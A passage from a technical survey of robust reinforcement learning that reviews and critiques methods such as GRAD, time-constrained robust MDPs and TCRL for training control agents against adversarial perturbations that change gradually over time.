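In 2016, Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalised the idea to $k$-rectangular sets (this $k$ is unrelated to the one in the car example). As Grand-Clément explains, the adversary's past choices can affect which set of choices it has next, but there are at most $k$ possible sets. An ordinary rectangular set has $k=1$, because past choices don't affect later ones. A cap of $D$ deviations has $k=D+1$, one set for each number of deviations already used. The method adds a label for the current set to the state, which makes the problem at most $k$ times as large. It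 covers only problems of fixed length, and the agent must observe the transition probabilities that the adversary chose, not just the resulting state. Gradual perturbations don't fit any finite $k$ if they can take every value in a range, because each value leaves a different set of next values.

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee et al., 2020) also studies an attacker that perturbs the agent's actions and can spread a fixed budget over several future steps. The attacker can save its budget for the moments when the agent is most vulnerable. Spreading the budget did more damage than using the same amount one step at a time.

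Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, used an episode-wide budget for a defence. They limit the total Euclidean size of all the changes to the agent's observations:

$$\sum_t\|p_t\|_2^2\le B^2 .$$

The agent adds random noise to each observation before acting, which makes its behaviour less sensitive to small changes. The method uses many test episodes to compute a lower bound on the expected reward. With high confidence, this bound holds against any adversary within the budget, including one that adapts to what it sees. In the car example, a budget of $B=0.4$ would allow four errors of 0.2, or a constant error of 0.028 over 200 steps.

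None of these episode-wide limits makes perturbations change gradually. A cap of two deviations still lets an adversary reverse the sensor error from one step to the next, which is enough to push the car with $k=1.2$ out of its lane. The squared total has the same weakness, because it doesn't depend on the direction of each error. The cap also rules out a constant error of one centimetre, the most gradual kind, because it would count as 200 deviations over 200 steps. Mannor and colleagues reduce this problem with a version that counts small deviations as less than a full deviation. An error of one centimetre out of a possible 20 would then count as a twentieth of a deviation per step, or ten deviations over the episode.

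## Training against perturbations that change gradually, 2023 to 2025

An adversary with a budget for the whole episode can still reverse its perturbation from one step to the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues ruled out such reversals in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023; final version presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024), which proposed a training method called GRAD (Game-theoretic Response approach for Adversarial Defense). Their adversary must keep each perturbation within the per-step budget $\varepsilon$ and within $\bar\varepsilon$ of the previous one. The second limit matters only if $\bar\varepsilon$ is below $2\varepsilon$, and Liang and colleagues usually set it to $\varepsilon/5$. The adversary then needs five steps to go from zero to full strength, and ten to go from full strength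 in one direction to full strength in the opposite direction.

Liang and colleagues give two reasons besides realism to train against such an adversary. First, they expect a steady push in one direction to unbalance a robot more than alternating pushes. This depends on the system, since a car that overcorrects is more vulnerable to alternating errors. Second, they argue that limiting the adversary's choices at each step makes a harmful attack easier to find, and one of their experiments supports this.

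### Policy-space response oracles

GRAD treats training as a game in which the adversary's gain is the agent's loss, and it adapts a general method for large games called policy-space response oracles. The method keeps a growing collection, or population, of policies for each player. Each round has four steps:

1. Play every agent policy against every adversary policy and record the average rewards in a payoff table.
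2. Compute the equilibrium of the game in which both players may use only the policies in the table. An equilibrium gives each player a mixture, a probability for each policy, such that neither player gains by changing its own mixture alone.
3. Train a new agent policy against adversaries drawn from the adversary's mixture, and a new adversary against agents drawn from the agent's mixture. These are the players' best responses.
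4. Add both to the populations and repeat, until the new policies bring almost no gain.

Suppose a car can prepare for wind from the left, prepare for wind from the right, or prepare for neither and correct as it goes. The rewards are:

| Agent | Wind from the left | Wind from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares for left | 10 | 2 |
| Prepares for right | 2 | 10 |
| Corrects as it goes | 7 | 7 |

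Training starts with an agent prepared for wind from the left and an adversary that produces it. The adversary's best response is wind from the right, and the agent then learns to prepare for that. Each player now has two policies, and at equilibrium each chooses between them with equal probability, which gives an average reward of 6. Against this adversary, a third policy that corrects for the wind as it goes earns 7, so the agent learns it. No choice of wind reduces the agent's reward below 7, so the method stops.

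If each player trained fully against only the other's latest policy, training would never find the third policy. The best response to either wind alone is to prepare for that wind, so the two players would keep cycling through the same policies. Liang and colleagues also contrast GRAD with ATLA, the earlier alternating method, which trains each player for only a few iterations per round. They consider this too few for the players to find best responses to each other.

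GRAD ends with a mixture of policies. The agent draws one policy from its population, and the equilibrium value is the average over these draws. In the example, the half-and-half mixture earns 6 on average, but an adversary that knows which policy the agent drew can reduce this to 2.

A coupled adversary has to keep track of its last perturbation. Liang and colleagues' published algorithm doesn't list that perturbation among the adversary's inputs, but both players use a recurrent network (an LSTM with 64 units), which can carry the information from step to step.

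### What the convergence result covers

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium in problems with a finite horizon and a fixed number of discrete actions. The proof uses exploitability, the sum of the returns each player could get from a best response to the other's current mixture, which is zero at an equilibrium. In the wind example, when both players toss a coin, the agent's best response returns 7 and the adversary's returns −6, so the exploitability is 1.

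Suppose every trained response comes within $\xi/4$ of the true best response. If the trained responses gain less than $\xi/2$ in total, the true best responses gain less than $\xi$, so the mixtures are within $\xi$ of an equilibrium. Otherwise, at least one of the new policies isn't yet in its population. There are only finitely many deterministic policies to add, so the process must end.

This last step also requires a finite number of possible observations, because infinitely many observations would allow infinitely many policies even with only two actions. As far as the proof shows, the method may add every policy before it stops. There are already 59,049 memoryless policies that pick one of three steering commands for each of ten sensor readings. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that policy-space response oracles can take exponentially long in some games, though in others they are much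 faster than alternative methods.

The result doesn't apply to the paper's own experiments, where robots choose continuous forces based on continuous readings. There is also no guarantee that a neural network's response is within any given distance of the best one, so GRAD is a heuristic for these robots.

### GRAD's results

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on five simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They trained each version with ten random seeds and reported the run with the median score under attack, to avoid selecting an unusually good run. They also trained an adversary from scratch against each finished agent.

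The experiments on observation attacks compared GRAD with WocaR-RL, which estimates the worst case without training an attacker, and with two versions of PA-ATLA, which trains against an attacker called PA-AD that plans over whole episodes. One version trained against ordinary PA-AD and the other against a coupled PA-AD, the kind of attacker GRAD trained with. Under coupled attacks, GRAD scored on average 45% higher than the strongest baseline.

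The second version of PA-ATLA, an important control, also trained on coupled attacks, so exposure to such attacks can't by itself explain GRAD's lead over it. The lead may come from GRAD's population of opponents or from the length of its training. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, whereas the ATLA baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the task's difficulty. The totals aren't strictly comparable because GRAD divides its steps among several policies, but a baseline given the same number of steps would have made the result much clearer. The experiments also don't show how well GRAD would do if trained against uncoupled adversaries, because all its agents trained against coupled ones.

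For attacks on actions, GRAD was compared with WocaR-RL and Tessler and colleagues' two action-robust models. On Humanoid, GRAD led by 17% under uncoupled attacks and by 40% under coupled ones. In a separate test, random noise replaced the agent's action with a probability of up to 20%. GRAD again did better than the action-robust models, although it hadn't trained on such noise.

A third set of tests used an adversary that attacks observations and actions together. A single learned director chooses how the agent's behaviour should change, and separate procedures turn that choice into a false observation and a change in the action. GRAD beat all the baselines, including a version of ATLA trained on the same coupled, mixed attacks. It led by more than 20% on Humanoid under uncoupled attacks, and by between 10% and about 30% across the tasks under coupled ones.

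Liang and colleagues published most of these results as bar charts. They give exact scores for a variant of the coupled attack on observations, in which the limit $\bar\varepsilon$ applies to the average of the last ten perturbations instead of the last one:

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 ± 249 | 2,137 ± 258 | 3,669 ± 312 | 2,689 ± 189 | 1,573 ± 232 |
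| WocaR-RL | 2,256 ± 332 | 2,619 ± 198 | 4,228 ± 283 | 3,229 ± 178 | 2,017 ± 213 |
| GRAD | 2,869 ± 228 | 3,134 ± 251 | 4,439 ± 287 | 3,617 ± 188 | 2,736 ± 269 |

GRAD scores highest on every task. Its lead over the better baseline ranges from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Humanoid and averages 19%, compared with 45% under the standard coupled attack. The size of GRAD's lead therefore depends a good deal on the exact way the attack links perturbations over time.

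They also changed the robots' physical properties and compared GRAD with a robust actor-critic method designed for such changes. GRAD scored higher on all three robots tested, though on Walker2d the difference (4,204 against 4,129) was smaller than the spread of the scores. On HalfCheetah GRAD scored 1,369 against 1,143, but this was 77% below its score of 6,047 without the change. Training against gradual perturbations evidently gave little protection against that change.

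Liang and colleagues argued that preparing for sudden reversals makes a policy needlessly cautious. If so, a policy trained on gradual perturbations should get more reward when nobody attacks it. They report that GRAD's reward without an attack was comparable to the baselines', and notably good on Humanoid. This shows that GRAD's robustness didn't reduce ordinary performance much, but it is weak evidence that the baselines were too cautious.

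### Why a tighter limit on the attacker did more damage

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues trained attackers with different values of the limit $\bar\varepsilon$ against already trained WocaR-RL and GRAD agents. The attacker with $\bar\varepsilon=0.02$ reduced WocaR-RL's reward considerably. As they relaxed the limit, WocaR-RL's reward went up, while GRAD's stayed about the same.

This can't be true of the best possible attackers, since a looser limit allows every attack that a tighter one does. Let $m(\bar\varepsilon)$ be the lowest expected reward that any attacker with that limit can cause, and $R(\bar\varepsilon)$ the expected reward under the attacker that training actually found. For any looser limit $\bar\varepsilon'$ at which WocaR-RL did better,

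$$m(\bar\varepsilon')\;\le\; m(0.02)\;\le\; R(0.02)\;<\;R(\bar\varepsilon').$$

The looser attackers therefore weren't optimal. Their results overstate WocaR-RL's true worst-case reward by at least the difference between $R(\bar\varepsilon')$ and $R(0.02)$, apart from random variation between test episodes.

A likely reason is the way attackers explore. A reinforcement learning algorithm tries new behaviour by adding randomness at each step. If an uncoupled attacker picks between two directions at random for each push, the chance that ten pushes in a row have the same direction is 1 in 512, so it seldom learns the effect of a sustained push. A tight limit on change makes every push last for a while, even at the start of training. Liang and colleagues similarly write that a smaller search space can make the adversary stronger in practice.

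WocaR-RL failed against the kind of adversary it was meant to withstand, because the per-step budget it was designed for already allows temporally coupled attacks. The standard test didn't reveal this weakness. Liang and colleagues present it instead as a vulnerability to temporal coupling, and they observed that the WocaR-RL agent in Humanoid tended to fall to one side under coupled attacks.

An agent's score under a trained attacker is an upper bound on its worst-case reward, because a better attacker may exist. This applies to the ATLA, PA-ATLA, WocaR-RL and GRAD results. GRAD's flat curve is consistent with real robustness, but it would also be flat if all the attackers had failed to exploit the same weakness.

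Testers can reduce the problem with little extra effort. They can train attackers with several values of $\bar\varepsilon$ and report the agent's lowest reward under any of them. They can also initialize an attacker that has a larger $\bar\varepsilon$ from one already trained with a smaller value, so that it starts with an attack that works. A constant error is also worth including, and it needs no training beyond a search for the best direction.

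### Limiting how fast the system changes

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, apply the same idea to the system itself. They describe its physical properties, such as masses and friction, by a list of parameters $\psi$. The adversary may change these as the episode unfolds, but only by a distance of at most $L$ per step:

$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L .$$

A pendulum's rod may wear or stretch over time, for example, but it won't double in length between two steps. The same parameters also apply in every state, so the adversary can't make the rod heavy when the pendulum is on the left and light when it is on the right.

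The limit makes the adversary's options depend on the current parameters, so Zouitine and colleagues add $\psi$ to the state. The best worst-case value then satisfies

$$v(s,\psi)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\|b\|\le L}\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s',\psi+b)\big],$$

where $b$ is the adversary's change to the parameters and the next state $s'$ follows from the new parameters $\psi+b$. They prove that repeated updates converge to this value. The proof doesn't require a rectangular uncertainty set, but it does require an agent that sees $\psi$.

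A real robot seldom has a display of its current friction, so they built three versions:

| Version | What the policy receives |
|---|---|
| Oracle | The current state and the true parameters |
| Stacked | The current state, the previous state and the previous action |
| Vanilla | The current state only |

The stacked version relies on the fact that a system's response to a known action contains information about its parameters. If a push moves the robot less than usual, the robot is probably heavier. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that one transition may not be enough to identify all the parameters.

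For the stacked and vanilla versions, they prove only that a policy's robust value can't change abruptly over time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and from one step to the next the transition probabilities change by at most $L_P$ in total and the rewards by at most $L_r$, the robust values at two times $t$ steps apart differ by at most

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}L_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}L_r\right)t .$$

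With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of $L_P$ is 9,900 and values can't exceed 100, so over 1,000 steps the bound is informative only if $L_P$ is below about 0.00001. The bound also doesn't guarantee that training finds a good policy.

Zouitine and colleagues also argue that, for rectangular sets, the limit on change doesn't exclude optimal solutions to the original robust problem, because the worst adversary can use one transition rule throughout. If so, the limit can't make policies much less cautious for such sets, since the adversary can move to that rule and keep it. Any benefit must come in problems like those in their experiments, where a few shared parameters govern all states and a change that is harmful in one state may be harmless in the next.

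### Results under drifting physics

The experiments used five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters. For Hopper, these were torso mass, thigh mass and ground friction. Zouitine and colleagues added the limit to two existing methods, M2TD3 and the method of Pinto and colleagues. Both train the agent against harmful parameter values and normally let these values change freely at every step. The comparison also included TD3, a standard algorithm without robust training, and domain randomisation, which trains on randomly drawn parameters.

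For each finished agent, they trained a new adversary for 5 million steps with $L=0.001$, on parameters rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These are the average rewards over ten runs, with the three new versions built on M2TD3:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2,259 | 1,808 | 777 | 1,893 |
| M2TD3 | 5,622 | 3,671 | 1,120 | 4,078 |
| Domain randomisation | 7,247 | 4,986 | 1,642 | 4,380 |
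| Vanilla, limited change | 7,181 | 6,516 | 2,511 | 4,964 |
| Stacked, limited change | 6,502 | 6,377 | 3,047 | 5,724 |
| Oracle, limited change | 7,268 | 7,507 | 3,386 | 5,344 |

The table omits the fifth robot, HumanoidStandup, because the paper's results for it are inconsistent. M2TD3 is slightly below TD3 in the raw scores but above it in the normalised ones. This affects the paper's averages, in which the vanilla version beats the stacked one by 2.90 to 2.10 on a scale where TD3 is 0 and M2TD3 is 1. Without HumanoidStandup, the normalised averages are about 3.4 for the oracle version, 3.0 for stacked and 2.6 for vanilla, so more information about the parameters probably helps.

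M2TD3 scored lower than domain randomisation on all four robots, which supports the claim that preparing for abrupt changes makes policies too cautious when changes are gradual. This caution also lowered its scores when the parameters didn't change. Averaged over 1,000 fixed combinations, M2TD3 scored 4,001 on HalfCheetah and the vanilla version scored 8,468.

In the new versions, Zouitine and colleagues also used a single adversary network in place of M2TD3's multiple candidates for the worst parameters and its procedure for resetting them. Some of the gain may come from this simpler design rather than from the limit on change.

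Pinto and colleagues' method also did better when the adversary could change the physics only gradually, but its results were less impressive. Without this limit, it scored only 240 on Hopper and 382 on HalfCheetah, well below ordinary TD3, probably because an adversary that can change the physics freely leaves the agent little to learn from. With the limit, it scored 1,475 and 4,989. But domain randomisation, which needs no adversary, did as well on HalfCheetah and better on Hopper and Walker. Zouitine and colleagues state that their agents outperformed domain randomisation, which is true of the versions built on M2TD3 on most tasks, but not of the version built on Pinto and colleagues' method.

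The starting parameters matter as much as the speed of change. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so with $L=0.001$ the adversary can move one parameter across its range at most once. On Ant, the vanilla version scored 7,181 against this adversary but −271 under the worst of the 1,000 fixed combinations, where M2TD3 scored 2,323. Because a fixed combination satisfies any limit on change, an adversary that could choose the starting parameters could do far more damage than the one tested. On the other three robots in the table, however, the vanilla version did somewhat better than M2TD3 under the worst fixed combination, although the scores varied widely between runs.

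Zouitine and colleagues checked whether their test adversaries had trained long enough. The agents' rewards dropped quickly as the adversaries learned and then levelled off, so the researchers concluded that the adversaries had converged. This rules out that training stopped while the adversaries were still clearly improving, but it doesn't show that they found the worst attack. A learner can also level off at a mediocre attack, which may be what happened to the loose attackers in the GRAD experiment.

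They also tested whether the agents could cope with parameters that changed faster than in training. The parameters started at random values and then moved randomly by up to 0.1 per step, 100 times the limit used in training. The better of the vanilla and stacked versions beat every baseline that had no access to the parameters on four of the five robots. On the fifth, Ant, domain randomisation was ahead by 7,572 to 7,554, effectively a tie. Random changes are a mild test, though. On Hopper, ordinary TD3 scored 1,944 in this test, almost twice as much as M2TD3.

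The new versions took 16 hours to train, the same as M2TD3. In practice, they mainly require a simulator whose uncertain parameters are known and adjustable. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that the policies may become less robust if the real system changes in ways those parameters don't describe.

### Detecting the perturbation

When a perturbation changes gradually rather than abruptly, its recent values help the agent estimate its current one. *Active Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Under Temporally Coupled Perturbations* (2025), published in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, builds on this. Its adversary perturbs the agent's actions but can change the perturbation only at a bounded rate, as with changes in wind speed or ocean currents. The agent has a diagnostic module that actively looks for such perturbations in unfamiliar environments, and adversarial training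 then maximises the agent's worst-case performance.

Perturbed actions are a sensible place to try a diagnostic module, because the agent can infer the perturbations from its commands and the true states that follow, as with the car in a crosswind. The stacked version of Zouitine and colleagues' method receives the same kind of evidence but has no separate part for interpreting it. In GRAD, the recurrent network has to interpret this evidence. Liang and colleagues note that the agent may be unable to detect a change to its actions from the data it collects in training, a weakness that a diagnostic module addresses directly.

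*Active Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Under Temporally Coupled Perturbations* reports that its method is considerably more robust to coupled perturbations than other methods on several continuous control tasks. However, an agent that acts on its diagnosis of the perturbation takes a risk. If the perturbation suddenly reverses, the agent's correction for the last one adds to the next, as when a car is steering against a gust of wind and the wind changes direction. Tests under uncoupled attacks are therefore especially important for this kind of method.

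### Reward as the only measure

All three methods train and score their agents on reward alone. GRAD's adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward, Zouitine and colleagues' adversary minimises the total reward that the agent maximises, and the agent with the diagnostic module maximises its worst-case performance. When the WocaR-RL agent fell to one side in Humanoid, the fall counted only as lost reward.

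We therefore can't tell from these results whether a policy trained on gradual perturbations would stay within a cost limit. Finding the highest cost under gradual perturbations requires a second adversary with the same two limits $\varepsilon$ and $\bar\varepsilon$, trained to maximise cost. Its equation is the one above for coupled perturbations, with a maximum in place of the minimum, so adding this adversary poses no new theoretical difficulty.

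## Methods that combine safety limits with coupled perturbations, 2026

Two methods from early 2026, TCRL and RADAR, aim to keep an agent within a cost limit while an adversary applies perturbations linked over time. Xu and colleagues posted TCRL as a preprint in February, and a three-page extended abstract appeared in May in the proceedings of AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. RADAR comes from a single-author preprint posted in March without peer review.

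### TCRL's attack

TCRL's adversary falsifies what the agent observes. Each perturbation has to stay within the per-step budget $\varepsilon$ and within a distance $\bar\varepsilon_t$ of the previous one. In GRAD the second limit is fixed, but here it changes during the episode:

$$\bar\varepsilon_t=\bar\varepsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|p_{t-1}\|,\qquad \|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\varepsilon_t .$$

The factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, so the limit grows after every nonzero perturbation and never shrinks. Xu and colleagues want the attack to become stronger over time without sudden changes of direction. In one of their examples, a roadside laser shines into a car's camera and slowly brightens until the car mistakes the glare for a lane marking and steers into oncoming traffic. In another, an attacker shifts a warehouse robot's position signal further and further to one side until the robot drives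 into an area with hazardous materials.

A fixed limit already allows both attacks. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the limit starts at 0.04 and grows with $\alpha=0.1$, an adversary that always uses the largest perturbation allowed reaches sizes of 0.04, 0.084, 0.136 and 0.2 in the first four steps. After that the limit rises by 0.02 per step. At step 21 it passes 0.4, twice the per-step budget, and stops restricting the adversary. About nine tenths of a 200-step episode therefore has no coupling.

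The appendix describes the search for each perturbation differently. There, the search moves the false reading to the nearest point within $\bar\varepsilon_t$ of the true state, which limits the size of the perturbation but not how much it changes from one step to the next. With $\bar\varepsilon_t=0.1$, a reading could be 0.1 too high at one step and 0.1 too low at the next. If the software follows the appendix, the attack isn't coupled even at the start.

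### The worst-case cost estimate

TCRL doesn't train an attacker to find the highest cost. Xu and colleagues argue that real attackers don't train alongside the agent, so an agent prepared for one learned attacker may break its cost limit against another. They estimate the worst case directly, with the operator from WocaR-RL adapted to cost:

$$(\Gamma^{\pi}Q_c)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal A_{adv}(s',\pi)}Q_c(s',a')\Big].$$

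As in WocaR-RL, $\mathcal A_{adv}(s',\pi)$ is the set of actions that the adversary can make the policy take in state $s'$. The method approximates this set with bounds on the network's output. A separate network, the cost critic, learns $Q_c$. Xu and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the policy's worst-case cost under observation attacks of size $\varepsilon$.

The maximum covers every reading within $\varepsilon$ of the true state, whatever the previous perturbation was, so this is the worst case for uncoupled perturbations. An exact estimate would cover coupled attacks too, but the method doesn't benefit from the assumption that perturbations change gradually. It would penalize the overcorrecting car from the earlier example, with $k=1.2$, for abrupt reversals that a coupled adversary can't produce.

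To match the attack as defined, the critic would also need the last perturbation $q$ and the current limit $b$ as inputs:

$$Q_c(s,a,q,b)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{\substack{\|p\|\le\varepsilon\\ \|p-q\|\le b'}}Q_c\big(s',\pi(s'+p),p,b'\big)\Big],\qquad b'=b+\alpha\|q\| .$$

TCRL's critic receives only the state and the action.

The published formulas also switch between maximum and minimum. The operator has a maximum, but the target for training the critic has a minimum:

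$$\underline c_t=c_t+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{adv}(s_{t+1},\pi)}Q_c(s_{t+1},a').$$

Suppose the adversary can make the agent choose either an action with a future cost of 0 or one with a future cost of 20. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no cost at the present step, the maximum gives a target of 19.8 and the minimum gives 0. A critic trained on the minimum would estimate the least harm the adversary could do. Xu and colleagues kept the minimum in the extended abstract.

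The minimum is probably a slip carried over from WocaR-RL, where it is correct because the quantity is reward. The convergence proof also uses minima and a reward, though the same argument works for a maximum. The appendix states that a set of actions larger than the true one gives a lower bound on the worst-case cost. That is true of a minimum, but a maximum over a larger set gives an upper bound. If the software also used the minimum, the estimate would be too low and the cost limit too lenient.

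### Limits on autocorrelation and entropy change

Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker studies the agent's past rewards, builds a model of the reward function from them, and uses it to choose perturbations that do more and more damage. They add two constraints to make this harder. The first limits how strongly rewards at different times resemble each other:

$$C_{corr}=\frac1{w^2}\sum_{k=1}^{w}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\big|\phi(\tilde r_t,\tilde r_{t-l})\big|\le\epsilon_{corr}.$$

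$\tilde r_t$ is the reward under attack, $w$ is the length of a time window, and $\phi$ is the correlation between $\tilde r_t$ and the reward $l$ steps earlier. The double sum includes the one-step lag $w$ times and the $w$-step lag only once, so it mostly penalises similarity between neighbouring rewards. Training uses the square of the correlation, which has a smooth gradient.

The second constraint divides the range of rewards into $N$ equal intervals and measures how evenly the last $w$ rewards are spread over them. If $p_i$ is the share that falls in interval $i$, the entropy and the limit on its change are

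$$H_t=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i,\qquad C_{ent}=|H_t-H_{t-1}|\le\epsilon_{ent}.$$

Xu and colleagues intend the limit to prevent abrupt shifts in the reward's distribution and to keep the reward unpredictable, but it serves only the first purpose. An agent that earns the same reward at every step has a reward entropy of zero throughout, so it meets the limit while being completely predictable. The limit's effect on abrupt shifts is modest, since only one reward enters the window and one leaves it at each step. With a window of ten, the entropy can never change by more than about 0.33 from one step to the next.

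The assumption about attackers is also questionable, because an attacker that can query the policy or knows its network doesn't need the reward history to find harmful readings. The coupled attacker in the paper's tests uses the agent's learned estimates of reward and cost, so the tests don't measure whether less correlated rewards make an attacker's forecasts worse. In many tasks, good behaviour also produces correlated rewards. A car that speeds up and slows down gradually earns similar rewards at neighbouring steps, and an agent can reduce that similarity only by making its reward fluctuate.

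### The combined objective

TCRL turns all three constraints into penalties, each with its own Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;V_r^{\pi}-\lambda_{cost}\big(\underline V_c^{\pi}-d\big)-\lambda_{corr}\big(C_{corr}-\epsilon_{corr}\big)-\lambda_{ent}\big(C_{ent}-\epsilon_{ent}\big).$$

$\underline V_c^{\pi}$ is the cost critic's highest value over the actions the adversary can bring about in the current state. PPO updates the policy, and a feedback controller adjusts the cost multiplier, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Because the critic uses the highest cost regardless of the multiplier, TCRL avoids the single-adversary failure described earlier.

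TCRL has no corresponding estimate for the lowest reward. The main text describes learning from episodes played under attack, but the pseudocode collects episodes by running the policy in the task without any step in which an attacker alters the readings.

### TCRL's results

Xu and colleagues trained a simulated ball and car on two tasks each. The tasks resemble the run and circle tasks described earlier, except that the circle task has a hazard zone to avoid. They compared TCRL with safe training without a defence, training under random noise, and training under the maximum-cost attack of Liu and colleagues. All four used the same underlying algorithm. Each result is an average over 50 episodes and ten random seeds.

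The coupled attacker tries to lower reward and raise cost at the same time. At each step it looks for the reachable action that minimises

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s_t,a)-\lambda\,Q_c^{\pi}(s_t,a),\qquad \lambda<1 .$$

The table shows the average cost per episode for TCRL and for the strongest of the three baselines, the agent trained on maximum-cost attacks.

| Task | Coupled attack: max-cost training | Coupled attack: TCRL | Max-cost attack: max-cost training | Max-cost attack: TCRL |
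|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 25.32 ± 27.69 | 3.84 ± 6.45 | 8.58 ± 39.47 | 15.56 ± 8.01 |
| Ball-Run | 29.32 ± 20.01 | 1.56 ± 1.41 | 4.58 ± 7.77 | 6.62 ± 7.44 |
| Car-Circle | 2.80 ± 4.64 | 2.38 ± 1.53 | 2.74 ± 3.03 | 7.58 ± 8.08 |
| Car-Run | 0.36 ± 0.23 | 0.18 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.25 | 0.72 ± 0.24 |

Under the coupled attack, TCRL had much lower costs than the baseline with the ball, but the differences with the car were small compared with the spread. Under the maximum-cost attack, the baseline had the lower cost in all four tasks, as expected, since it was trained on that attack. TCRL's highest average cost under any of the four attacks tested was lower than the baseline's with the ball (15.6 against 25.3, and 6.6 against 29.3) and higher with the car (7.6 against 5.4, and 0.72 against 0.44). By the cost limit of 5 that Liu and colleagues used, TCRL was safe under the coupled attack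 in every task and unsafe under the maximum-cost attack in three.

Without an attack, TCRL had no violations and earned between 7% and 17% less reward than the undefended agent. That loss was fairly small, since in three of the four tasks TCRL earned more than the agent trained on maximum-cost attacks.

Xu and colleagues claim in the introduction to the full paper that TCRL reduces cost under coupled attacks by up to "190.77 times". The figure comes from Car-Run, where the agent trained on random noise had a cost of 34.52 and TCRL had a cost of 0.18. The difference, 34.34, is about 190.8 times TCRL's cost. In the same task, TCRL's cost was half that of the agent trained on maximum-cost attacks. The largest reduction against that agent was in Ball-Run, where the agent's cost was about 19 times TCRL's.

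By contrast, the claim that reward increased by up to 1.34 times understates the gain, because Xu and colleagues divided each gain by TCRL's reward instead of the baseline's. Dividing by the baseline's reward shows that TCRL earned up to 1.53 times as much reward as a baseline under the coupled attack. Their extended abstract omits both claimed figures and reports numbers for Ball-Circle only.

### How strong the coupled attack was

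For all four TCRL policies, and often for the undefended ones, the maximum-cost attack caused higher costs than the coupled attack, which the paper calls the worst case. In Car-Circle, the undefended agent's cost was 2.7 under the coupled attack and 25.6 under the maximum-cost attack. In Car-Run, the costs were 31 and 282. The coupled attack was clearly more harmful only in Ball-Run, where it caused a cost of 242, compared with 11 for the maximum-cost attack. Because the two attacks have different aims, these numbers can't isolate the effect of coupling. Isolating it would require comparing two maximum-cost attackers that differ only in whether their perturbations have to change gradually.

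The rewards point to a more serious weakness in the test. The coupled attack should lower reward, but in all four tasks TCRL earned more under it than without any attack. In Car-Run, its reward rose from 760 to 900 while its cost rose from 0 to 0.18. The attacker tries to minimize an objective that gives cost a weight below 1, so this objective, measured in episode totals, rose from 760 to at least 899.7. An attacker can always leave the readings unchanged, so the best attack can't do worse than no attack, yet this one did worse by far more than the spread between episodes. The same happened in Ball-Run, where the reward rose from 1,032 to 1,155.

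Xu and colleagues explain that TCRL acts defensively, giving up some reward when nobody attacks it, and that this helps under attack. That could explain why TCRL loses less reward than the baselines, but not why its reward rises under an attack meant to lower it. It is more likely that the attack failed. The attacker chooses perturbations using the agent's own estimates of reward and cost, and if TCRL's training makes those estimates a poor guide, it will miss weaknesses that a better attacker would find. The low costs under the coupled attack are therefore weak evidence that TCRL is safe against coupled perturbations. Training a new attacker against the finished policy, as Liang and colleagues did for GRAD, would be a better test.

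The baselines include neither GRAD nor the method with a diagnostic module from *Active Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Under Temporally Coupled Perturbations*. Neither method has a cost limit, so a fair comparison would need to add a cost penalty to each. None of the baselines trained on coupled perturbations, whereas the GRAD experiments included a baseline that did. Xu and colleagues also left out the maximum-reward attack, which often caused higher cost than the maximum-cost attack in Liu and colleagues' tests.

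### What the parts of TCRL contribute

Xu and colleagues also trained one version without the worst-case cost estimate and another without the two limits on reward. Each cell shows average reward and cost under the coupled attack.

| Task | Full TCRL | Without the cost estimate | Without the reward limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 709, 3.84 | 699, 17.54 | 588, 0.00 |
| Ball-Run | 1,155, 1.56 | 1,169, 27.60 | 1,066, 2.73 |
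| Car-Circle | 177, 2.38 | 164, 4.75 | 126, 2.46 |
| Car-Run | 900, 0.18 | 862, 20.52 | 745, 0.00 |

Most of the safety comes from the cost estimate. Without it, costs rose in every task, and in Car-Run they rose from almost nothing to 20.5. This suggests that the software's cost estimate works roughly as intended. It doesn't rule out the minimum in the training target, though, because the method still takes a maximum over the current step's actions.

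The limits on reward raised reward in all four tasks, by 8% to 41%, but did not make the agent safer overall. Without them, cost fell to zero in two tasks and stayed within the spread in the other two. Xu and colleagues removed both limits together and tested the result only under the coupled attack, so it is unclear which of the two matters, or whether they would raise reward under other attacks. The gain also doesn't confirm that the limits work by hiding the reward function from an attacker.

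### RADAR

The other method, RADAR, comes from *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a preprint by Sayed Mahbub Hasan Amiri that is also the source of the lane-keeping example. The preprint defines two separate worst cases, the lowest reward and the highest cost that any allowed adversary can cause. The adversary must stay within physical limits, such as a sensor's range or a motor's maximum torque, which may depend on the state and the action.

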